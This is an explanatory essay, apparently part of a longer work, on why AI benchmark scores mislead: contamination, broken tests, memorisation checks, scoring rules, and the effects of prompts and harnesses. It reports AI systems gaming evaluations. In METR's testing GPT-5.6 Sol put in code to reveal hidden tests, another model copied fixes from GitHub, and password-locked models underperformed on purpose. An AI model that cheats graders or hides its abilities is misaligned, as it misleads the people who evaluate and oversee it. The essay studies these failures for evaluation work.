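*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It was always a risk for SWE-bench, the collection of real software issues that METR used in its study of maintainers, because the issues and their fixes are public.

One SWE-bench item comes from Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. Somebody reported that Django searched its database for the user even when a login attempt had no username. A contributor fixed this with two lines of code that stop the check early if the username or password is missing. The model starts from the code as it was before the fix, and its patch must pass both the hidden tests that failed before the fix and those that already passed.

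OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench items and keeping 500. By early 2026, progress on it had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One set of tests loads a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the issue.

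The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult items, so it means about 82 of the 500. If all 82 were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, just three points above the best score at the time. METR's smaller check found hardly any wrongly rejected patches, but OpenAI checked only items that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. Tests can also be too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that agents can pass 5.3% of the items in SWE-bench Verified without fixing the issue.

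OpenAI also looked for memorised fixes. It gave GPT-5 the details of each item, including the original fix, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line fix for the Django login item after being shown part of the item's description. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment in a different item word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from the item's ID alone. OpenAI published its clearest examples without a count, so we know that models from three companies had seen some of the items, but not how many.

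A faulty test can make an item measure a model's memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them need a setting called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. A model that could fix the bug but had never seen the later version would probably have failed.

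OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Its public part has 731 tasks, and the leading models' pass rate on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. In one task, the instructions specified a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests required two. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

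Some of the faults made tasks easier, which helps explain how a model could score 80.3% on a test with 30% of its tasks broken. The engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that checked too little. Some models may also have found the answers online. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the original fixes from GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Models certainly improved during the eight months, but we can't tell from the published scores how much of the 57-point rise came from that improvement.

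Dan and colleagues released a repaired version of the benchmark in October 2026. They changed 391 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642. A second engineer checked each instruction rewritten in the main review by solving the task from the text alone. The new harness blocks internet access and grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project. Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%.

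A jump from 80.3% on the old version to 99.4% on the new one would be a poor measure of progress. Of the 27 repaired instructions the researchers examined, 18 belonged to tasks that every system had failed before the repair, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18 tasks. The original fixes are also older than the models, so the models may have memorised them. The repaired benchmark is nearly useless for comparing the best models, but it can still separate cheaper ones. It can also alert a company to a fault in its product if the product fails a task that every recent system solves. Newly written tasks avoid the problem of old public fixes, but *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) notes that the strongest agents are also bunched together at the top of the leaderboards for those tasks.

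### Wrong answers in a private test

FrontierMath shows that private questions can be faulty too. Expert mathematicians wrote its problems, which typically take a specialist several hours each, and Epoch AI has published only a handful. In May 2026, Epoch AI said on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, leaving 338. In the hardest tier, 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal.

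Keeping the problems private probably made these errors harder to find, because outsiders couldn't check the answers. Access is also a concern, since OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Epoch AI also scored selected notable models on the corrected problems. Otherwise, the corrections would have made the first model tested on the new version look like an improvement. Errors in an answer key may have little effect on a ranking, since every model loses the same points, but they can badly distort a claim about how much of the test remains unsolved.

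### One model with three results

Models sometimes pass by exploiting the grader. Dan and colleagues found that, under SWE-Bench Pro's original set-up, a script could get full marks without touching the project's code, just by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED".

A tester who detects cheating still has to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced that decision when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, and it detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested on its usual harness. In one case, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

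| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three figures come from the same runs of the same model, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

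Each rule has a drawback. If cheating counts as failure, a model that could have solved a task honestly gets no credit for it, so the result may underestimate its capability. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the model never did. Leaving those attempts out sounds neutral, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

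Anyone following a time-horizon chart should check whether the scoring rule changed between the points being compared. Even under a fixed rule, more frequent cheating can produce a trend that has little to do with skill.

### Changing the items to test for memory

OpenAI's questioning showed that models could recite some fixes, but it did not measure how much their scores depended on doing so. To estimate this effect, researchers give models new or altered items that should be equally difficult. If models are less accurate on these items than on the originals, familiarity with the originals probably helped.

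An early example is GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths word problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set written to match GSM8K. Some models lost up to 8% accuracy on the new problems, and models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to lose more. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

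*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) used 100 templates to generate problems. According to *LPDS* (2026), each template keeps the solution steps of one GSM8K problem but leaves the names and numbers blank. A problem about a baker who makes 12 loaves and sells 5 could become one about a potter who makes 31 bowls and sells 14. *GSM-Symbolic* reported lower scores across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

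That conclusion went too far. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 open-weight models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. It also found that the new problems tended to contain larger numbers, so some of the lost accuracy could have come from harder arithmetic.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to software in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing the bugs or how the code behaved. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the part near the bug. For example, "QuerySet", a name familiar to Django programmers, might become "LedgerSuite". The system translated the model's commands and final patch back into the original names, so the official tests could still grade the patch.

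With all the changes applied, GPT-5.1's score fell from 44.6% to 36.2%, GPT-5.4-mini's from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had the largest drop, 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on 300 items with strong signs of memorisation. Renaming accounted for more of the loss than any other single change, while rewording the issue made almost no difference. Paraphrasing the question, the easiest check for memorisation, would therefore have missed most of the effect here.

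The disguise might lower scores because strange names make code harder for anyone to understand. Chen and colleagues tested this by disguising 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it, which supports their explanation. But if the disguise had cut its successes by the same proportion as on the older tasks, the model would have solved only four or five fewer, and chance could hide a change that small. The result also doesn't distinguish memory of a particular fix from long familiarity with Django, which helps human programmers too. Each model kept most of its score when the tasks were disguised, so memorisation can't explain the whole score.

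Rewriting can also make a problem easier. *RePro* (2026) describes a set of rewritten maths problems with verified answers. One small model, Qwen2-1.5B, lost 21.1 points on the easiest level. Some other models improved, often because the new wording was clearer. A fair comparison needs evidence that the old and new problems are equally difficult, such as scores from people or from models that could not have seen either set.

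Another check is to give a model the start of an item and ask it to continue word for word. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), the models that could complete more known riddles from the first 40% of the words also solved more of them, with a correlation of 0.88 across nine models. But larger models might be better at both reciting and reasoning, so the correlation doesn't show that reciting caused the success. Some developers now remove suspect items. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic did so for its headline SWE-bench scores when it released Claude Opus 4.7. This may give a cleaner result, but it changes the set of items, so the new score doesn't belong on the same trend line as scores from the full set.

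### The pelican on a bicycle

Developers can also improve a score without having the test's answers, by training on tasks that resemble the test. For several years, the software developer Simon Willison has asked new models to write an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. SVG is a text format that describes a picture as shapes and coordinates, so a language model can draw by writing it. The test became famous enough that people started asking whether AI companies trained for it.

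Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that a company that trained its models to draw this image would get caught, because he would test other animals on other vehicles and see whether those drawings were much worse. He also pointed out that the best pelicans still looked terrible. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, denied that OpenAI optimised for SVG art.

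Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, carried out the check properly. He paired eight animals with six vehicles and asked each of seven models to draw every pair three times, which gave 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each drawing from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well the two fitted together. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the famous pelican and bicycle pair 42nd of 48.

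Since pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw, Castillo also checked whether any company's model did better on them than the difficulty of each pair would predict. None had a statistically significant advantage on the pelican-bicycle combination, and the largest, 0.35 points for GLM-5.2, was well within chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better than expected on bicycles in general, but with 21 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result. Willison (2026) praised the work and said he had only done random spot-checks himself.

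The experiment makes a large, targeted effort by a single company unlikely, but it does not rule out smaller ones, because the margin of error was about 0.6 points either way. The statistical analysis also compared companies only with each other. If all seven had trained for the pelican to a similar degree, no company would have stood out, and the combination would have appeared easier to draw. The low ranking of the pelican drawings is better evidence against that possibility.

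Castillo also notes that his test can't detect training on SVG drawing in general, which he says Google does openly. Such training doesn't spoil the pelican as a marker of how well models draw in SVG, because they really do get better at it. But people sometimes treat the pelican as a sign of general intelligence, and then it would mislead them even if no company had ever trained on a pelican.

### Replacing a marker without breaking the series

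When a test becomes too easy to track progress, evaluators need a harder one, but they can't plot a score of 30% on the new test directly after 95% on the old one. To connect the two sets of scores, they can run both tests on the same models for a while, with the same settings and preparation. The overlap should begin before the old test saturates, because at least some models need to score in the middle range on both. Starting early also helps because companies withdraw old models, and outsiders can then no longer run them on a new test.

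The Epoch Capabilities Index does this across many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. It gives every model one number for its capability and every benchmark two numbers, one for its difficulty and one for how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A simple version of the S-shaped curve that connects them is:

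score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Scores flatten near zero (or the score from guessing) when capability is far below the difficulty, and near 100% when it is far above. A computer then searches for the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. Models don't need scores on every benchmark, as long as enough of them have been tested on overlapping sets.

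In this invented example, the old test has a difficulty of 0, the new one has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 1.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | 98% | 73% | 4 |

On the old test, the step from A to B looks almost four times as large as the step from B to C, but on the linked scale the two steps are equal. The old test understates C's improvement because C's score is close to the maximum. The linked scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, the leading models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

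Ho and colleagues say that a single number oversimplifies capability. A model can be excellent at maths and poor at using a web browser. If the old test measured maths and the new test measured browser use, a smooth line on the chart would hide the switch from one skill to the other. Their method also carries over the faults of the benchmarks it uses, and its estimates depend on how testers ran each model.

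Contamination can distort the link between the old and new tests. If recent models have memorised parts of the old test, the method overestimates their capability. Their uncontaminated scores on the new test then make the new test look harder than it is, and later models get too much credit for doing well on it. Broken questions cause the opposite problem at the top of the scale. A model that answers every sound MMLU question correctly still scores only about 93%, so a curve with an upper limit of 100% will underrate it. A tester should therefore fix or remove the broken questions before the overlap begins, rescore every model on the corrected test, and keep the old and new scores available separately so that others can check the link.

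## What does a failure on a marker show?

Even when a marker has sound questions, a reliable grader and no leaked answers, a failure shows less than a pass. If a model correctly multiplies two new ten-digit numbers without tools, it can do so under those conditions, because it could not get a twenty-digit answer right by luck. If the grader marks its answer wrong, the model may be unable to multiply such numbers, or it may have answered without working through the problem, run out of tokens, or given the right number in a form the grader rejected.

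While experimenting with GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model in 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model generate text. GPT-3 could fail because of a badly written prompt, too few examples or unsuitable settings, and any one reply was only one of many it might have given.

### Do blades of grass have eyes?

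In 2020 the programmer Kevin Lacker looked for questions that would expose GPT-3 as a machine. He reported in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* that it correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight, but also answered that the sun and a blade of grass each have one. He concluded that GPT-3 couldn't respond that a question was nonsense.

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes how Nick Cammarata of OpenAI added to the prompt an introduction about a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then objected to nonsense, so Lacker's results had not shown that it couldn't. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and Lacker's prompt was a series of questions with straight answers.

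Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, then tried a similar prompt that also allowed the answer "I don't know". GPT-3 sometimes replied "yo be real" to meaningful questions, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. The new prompts had clearly made GPT-3 object more often, but how well it could tell sense from nonsense was much less clear. Measuring that requires a test that includes both kinds of question and counts wrong objections as well as missed ones.

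### When failures add up

Repeated failure is good evidence that a model lacks an ability if a model with the ability would probably have passed at least once. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it, and that a model with the ability would fail any single attempt half the time. After *k* independent failures:

chance that the model lacks the ability = 1 / (1 + 0.5^*k*)

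One failure raises the chance from 50% to 67%, and five raise it to 97%.

Attempts are rarely independent, though. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fault in the set-up that would make even a capable model fail every time, such as a grader that can't read its replies. Then the figure can't go above 83%, however often the tester repeats the question. Five attempts with different wording, examples, reasoning settings and software are therefore more informative than a thousand identical ones.

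The choice of harness alone can turn many passes into failures. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three harnesses on tasks that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst harness, after he excluded runs affected by a software defect. One of the harnesses also had slightly different tools, which may account for part of the gap. He had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the harness, but among the Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most from a better harness on these tasks.

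A tester can also include easy items in the same format. If a model fails at ten-digit multiplication but gets two-digit problems right under the same conditions, the prompt and the grader probably work. If it fails at both, the tester should check the prompt and the grader for faults before drawing any conclusion about the model.

### A test made only of primes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. The first version of the paper used 500 questions about whether a number, such as 17,077, is prime, and told the models to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four.

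Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that all the numbers in the test were prime. A model would therefore get full marks by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". They argued that GPT-4 had mostly switched from the first habit to the second, and that the test had made this look like a lost ability.

A balanced set, with equal numbers of primes and composites (numbers that are not prime), exposes such a habit. Let *p* be the share of primes that a model calls prime, and *q* the share of composites that it calls prime. Its score on the balanced set is:

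score = 50% + (*p* − *q*) / 2

A model that ignores the number has the same *p* and *q*, so it scores 50% whichever answer it prefers.

| Model's behaviour | Primes only | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Says "prime" 97.6% of the time, whatever the number | 97.6% | 50% |
| Says "prime" 2.4% of the time, whatever the number | 2.4% | 50% |
| Always works out the right answer | 100% | 100% |

The primes-only test can't distinguish the first model from the third, so even GPT-4's near-perfect score in March was weak evidence of ability. A pass is good evidence of an ability only if a model without it would probably fail.

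In the revised paper, which added composites, GPT-4 scored 84% in March and 51% in June. By the formula, the gap between *p* and *q* fell from 68 percentage points to 2. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the 2.4% mostly reflected a habit, since the June version did no better than guessing. But the March version could partly tell primes from composites, so GPT-4's replies did get worse.

The June version seems to have stopped writing out its working. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked the models to count happy numbers. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) Without an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 27.0% right in March and 32.0% in June. With the instruction, it got 83.6% in March but only 35.2% in June. Almost all of the decline came from losing the benefit of that instruction,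 and a different instruction might have restored it.

The code test had a simpler fault. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and submitted the replies unedited. The share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed the site's tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. But the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June score rose to 70%. With only 50 problems, the increase from March could be chance, but the results no longer showed a decline in programming ability. The formatting change still mattered to any business whose software ran the replies directly, because GPT-4 had been told to return only code and no longer did.

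### Puzzles that get longer

In June 2025 a team at Apple published a much broader claim based on failures. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They chose four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers along a line and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models had to list every move without using tools,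 and a simulator checked the list. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail with eight, which take 255. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

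*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, objected that some of the puzzles were impossible to pass. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write down, so a 15-disk solution would need around 330,000 tokens, about five times the limit of 64,000. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the simulator counted every attempt at those sizes as a failure. In someone else's rerun of the Tower of Hanoi, a model had written that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short.

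Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always got it right, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, but he could not afford enough trials for a firm result.

In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks and the River Crossing results for six or more pairs, but kept their main conclusion. The Tower of Hanoi failures began at seven or eight disks. The eight-disk solution has 255 moves, which by Lawsen's estimate take only about 2,550 tokens to list, and the first error typically came around move 40. River Crossing failures began at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

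Lawsen accepts that the failures began well below the token limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short. That could explain incomplete lists of moves, but not lists with illegal moves. His own test asked for a program that solves the puzzle, which is a different task from carrying out the steps. Someone who knows the rules of long division perfectly can still make a mistake while dividing a 200-digit number. Shojaee and colleagues also point out that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could write one from memory.

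A constant error rate per step can also look like a sudden collapse, as in long multiplication. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the puzzle's size. It would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and nine disks less than 1%. But a 1% error rate can't explain the failures on three-pair River Crossing, which takes 11 moves, because a model with that rate would solve it about 90% of the time.

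A model that fails a task 25 times out of 25 may still be able to do it occasionally. If its true success rate were 11%, it would fail all 25 attempts about one time in twenty.

Later reruns gave each side some support. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models still struggled with about eight disks even when they could give the moves in stages, so output limits did not fully explain the failures. But the models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions. Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. They gave the models the strategy, had them work out one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. That harness accounts for much of the success, but the result shows that a language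 model's errors do not necessarily prevent it from being used to complete such a long task.

The evidence shows only that reasoning models from early 2025, working alone and without tools, could not reliably write out long sequences of moves, which is a narrower claim than the one Apple's team made. None of the main models in the study came out after February 2025, so the results are weak evidence about what current models can do.

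### Training as a way of asking

Sometimes a model fails a task whatever prompt a tester tries. The tester can then use light fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on examples of the task, to find out whether the model has an ability that the prompts did not bring out.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether further training can reveal a model's hidden abilities. They built *password-locked* models, which did a task well when the prompt contained a password and imitated a weaker model when it didn't. A tester without the password would have concluded that the models lacked the ability. But further training on a few good answers, without the password, often restored the ability and sometimes restored other locked abilities too.

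If a model still fails after this kind of training, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than a failure with prompts alone. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers created the locks themselves, and training may not recover abilities as easily when they are hard to reach for other reasons.

A pass after training is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model the task. For example, Llama 3's accuracy at counting a given letter doubled after further training, but the model may have learned to count letters from that training. The amount of training can help show whether the model already had the skill. If 20 translated sentences are enough for a model to translate a thousand new ones into Welsh, it must already have known most of the vocabulary, since 20 sentences can't contain it. If it needs 100,000 sentences, it may have learned the language from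 them. The tester can also give the same examples to a model that has never seen Welsh. If that model improves just as much, the examples probably taught the skill.

### Walking to the car wash

Strong models can still fail trick questions. Epoch AI noted in a May 2026 article that some models recommend walking when somebody asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to get their car cleaned. The article's writer also had a favourite school maths problem that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong, though people do too.

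The car wash mistake shows that a model can give a silly answer to an easy question, probably because the question resembles the more common one of whether to drive a short distance. It doesn't show that the model lacks the information that the car has to be at the car wash. A tester could check by asking where the car needs to be, or by asking the original question 100 times. If 90 of the answers are "drive", the model can answer correctly but doesn't do so reliably.

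These questions usually become famous because somebody went looking for failures. If a model gets 99% of everyday questions right, a person who tries 300 of them will find about three mistakes, and people share those. A fixed set of questions gives a better estimate of how common such mistakes are. On SimpleBench, a benchmark of questions like these, models have come close to the average human score over about a year and a half, according to Epoch AI.

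Unreliability can still be serious. If an agent makes 50 decisions in a row with a 2% chance of a silly mistake each time, it has a 64% chance of making at least one. The harm depends on whether the agent notices the mistake. Epoch AI suspects that models would catch many such mistakes during a larger task, but offers no measurements. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent can work unsupervised should measure how often it makes these mistakes and how often it corrects them.

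### Old failures in new papers

A published failure may describe a model that was already out of date when the researchers tested it. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how common this is. They searched a catalogue of academic work for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They narrowed 112,303 candidates to 18,574 by having a language model screen the titles and abstracts.

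For each paper, they took the strongest model tested and compared it with the best model available at the time of the test. They measured the difference on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. (The paper's abstract gives 10.85. Starace attributes that figure to an audit of 4,766 papers, but 4,766 is the number of full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could read. The 10.45 comes from 12,668 papers.)

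The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed delay between testing and publication. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date, so for the other papers Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, it was 3.52. Papers that state their dates may be more careful in other ways, so 3.52 may be too low for the rest. The evidence that academic papers tend to test older or weaker models is strong, but the headline figure is not precise.

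Many papers also leave out how the researchers ran the model. Among full texts that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether that mode was on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general instead of about the model tested.

Old failures are more misleading than old passes. If GPT-4 could do a task in 2023, then AI could do that task, even if a newer model fails it. But a reader in 2026 learns little about current models from a task that GPT-4 could not do. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures would now be passes. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in the papers published in the first quarter of 2026.

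## How much can prompts, settings and harnesses move the score of an unchanged model?

When a paper doesn't report the reasoning mode or the harness, the omitted setting may have affected the score a great deal or hardly at all. In recent experiments that kept the model fixed, rewording a multiple-choice test changed the score by about six points, which could have been chance. Having a different company host an open model halved its score in the worst case. Changing the harness has moved scores by as little as less than one point and as much as 100 points.

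### Changing the words

Prompts used to have very large effects on scores. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" to maths problems they gave a version of GPT-3. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of simple word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Getting a model to write out its working like this is called *chain-of-thought prompting*.

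Even formatting can change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) varied details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. These changes don't affect what a question means, but they moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, by up to 76 points.

Reasoning models write out their working without being asked, so asking them to think step by step adds little. But the working matters as much as ever. Cutting GPT-5's reasoning to the minimum lowered its multiplication score by more than Kojima's prompt raised GPT-3's score on MultiArith.

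In December 2025, Epoch AI examined four software packages for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each package used a different prompt, only two of which asked the model to think step by step, and the default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. A single run on 198 questions has a standard error of about three points, and repeated runs of one configuration varied by about as much as the different configurations did, so the prompt wording may have had no effect.

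*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared two styles of prompt on the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss. One sounded like an exam and asked the model to show its work, and the other like an ordinary request for an answer. The exam style made the model's reasoning longer, often by hundreds of characters, but did not consistently improve its accuracy. It also made the model less likely to give only the answer when the task required that, which could lower its score under a strict grader.

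Both results come from the gpt-oss family, and neither repeats the older experiments, so we can't infer exactly how much of the 76-point effect remains. They suggest that a careful tester no longer has to worry much about the wording of a simple question. Long tasks are different because their prompts also describe which tools the model has and how to use them.

### The same model from different companies

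An open-weight model's score can depend on which company runs it and sells access to it, even though the weights should be the same. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different companies. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

Many of the lost points came from how companies served the model, not from the quality of its answers. Some companies rejected requests when too many arrived at once. Others returned empty replies or cut replies off before the model had finished. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer some GPQA-Diamond questions, but several companies set a lower limit.

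A fault that was harder to spot arose when Epoch AI reached Amazon's hosting service through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to others. The reasoning-effort setting got lost on the way, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Someone who tested only that route would have concluded that effort makes no difference to the model.

Epoch AI deliberately counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. For its published benchmark scores, it normally reruns failed requests until the errors are gone, so those scores would differ less between companies. But an empty or shortened reply doesn't always come with an error message, and a less careful tester could easily mistake it for a failure by the model. These problems affected newer models more than established ones, so the first independent scores for a new open model are the least reliable.

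The programming interface can also affect a model's score, even when the same company serves the model. In tau-bench, a model acts as a customer-service agent while another model plays the customer. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported that its model scored 23 points higher on this test through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface. Both figures come from companies that want people to use their interfaces.

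### Changing the harness

Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects more examples. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with the leaderboard's standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. That difference is about twice the gap between the first and sixth models in the standard harness, which scored 45.9% and 41.0%. These scores come from a leaderboard published by the company Morph. On a short version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a harness built for software tasks and 34% with a general-purpose one.

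From evidence like this, Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks, as long as the models have similar capability. But that condition makes the claim easy to meet, because if two models are equally good, any harness effect will be larger than the difference between them. The examples are also the striking ones, since papers rarely focus on harnesses that produce nearly the same score.

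### Every model in every harness

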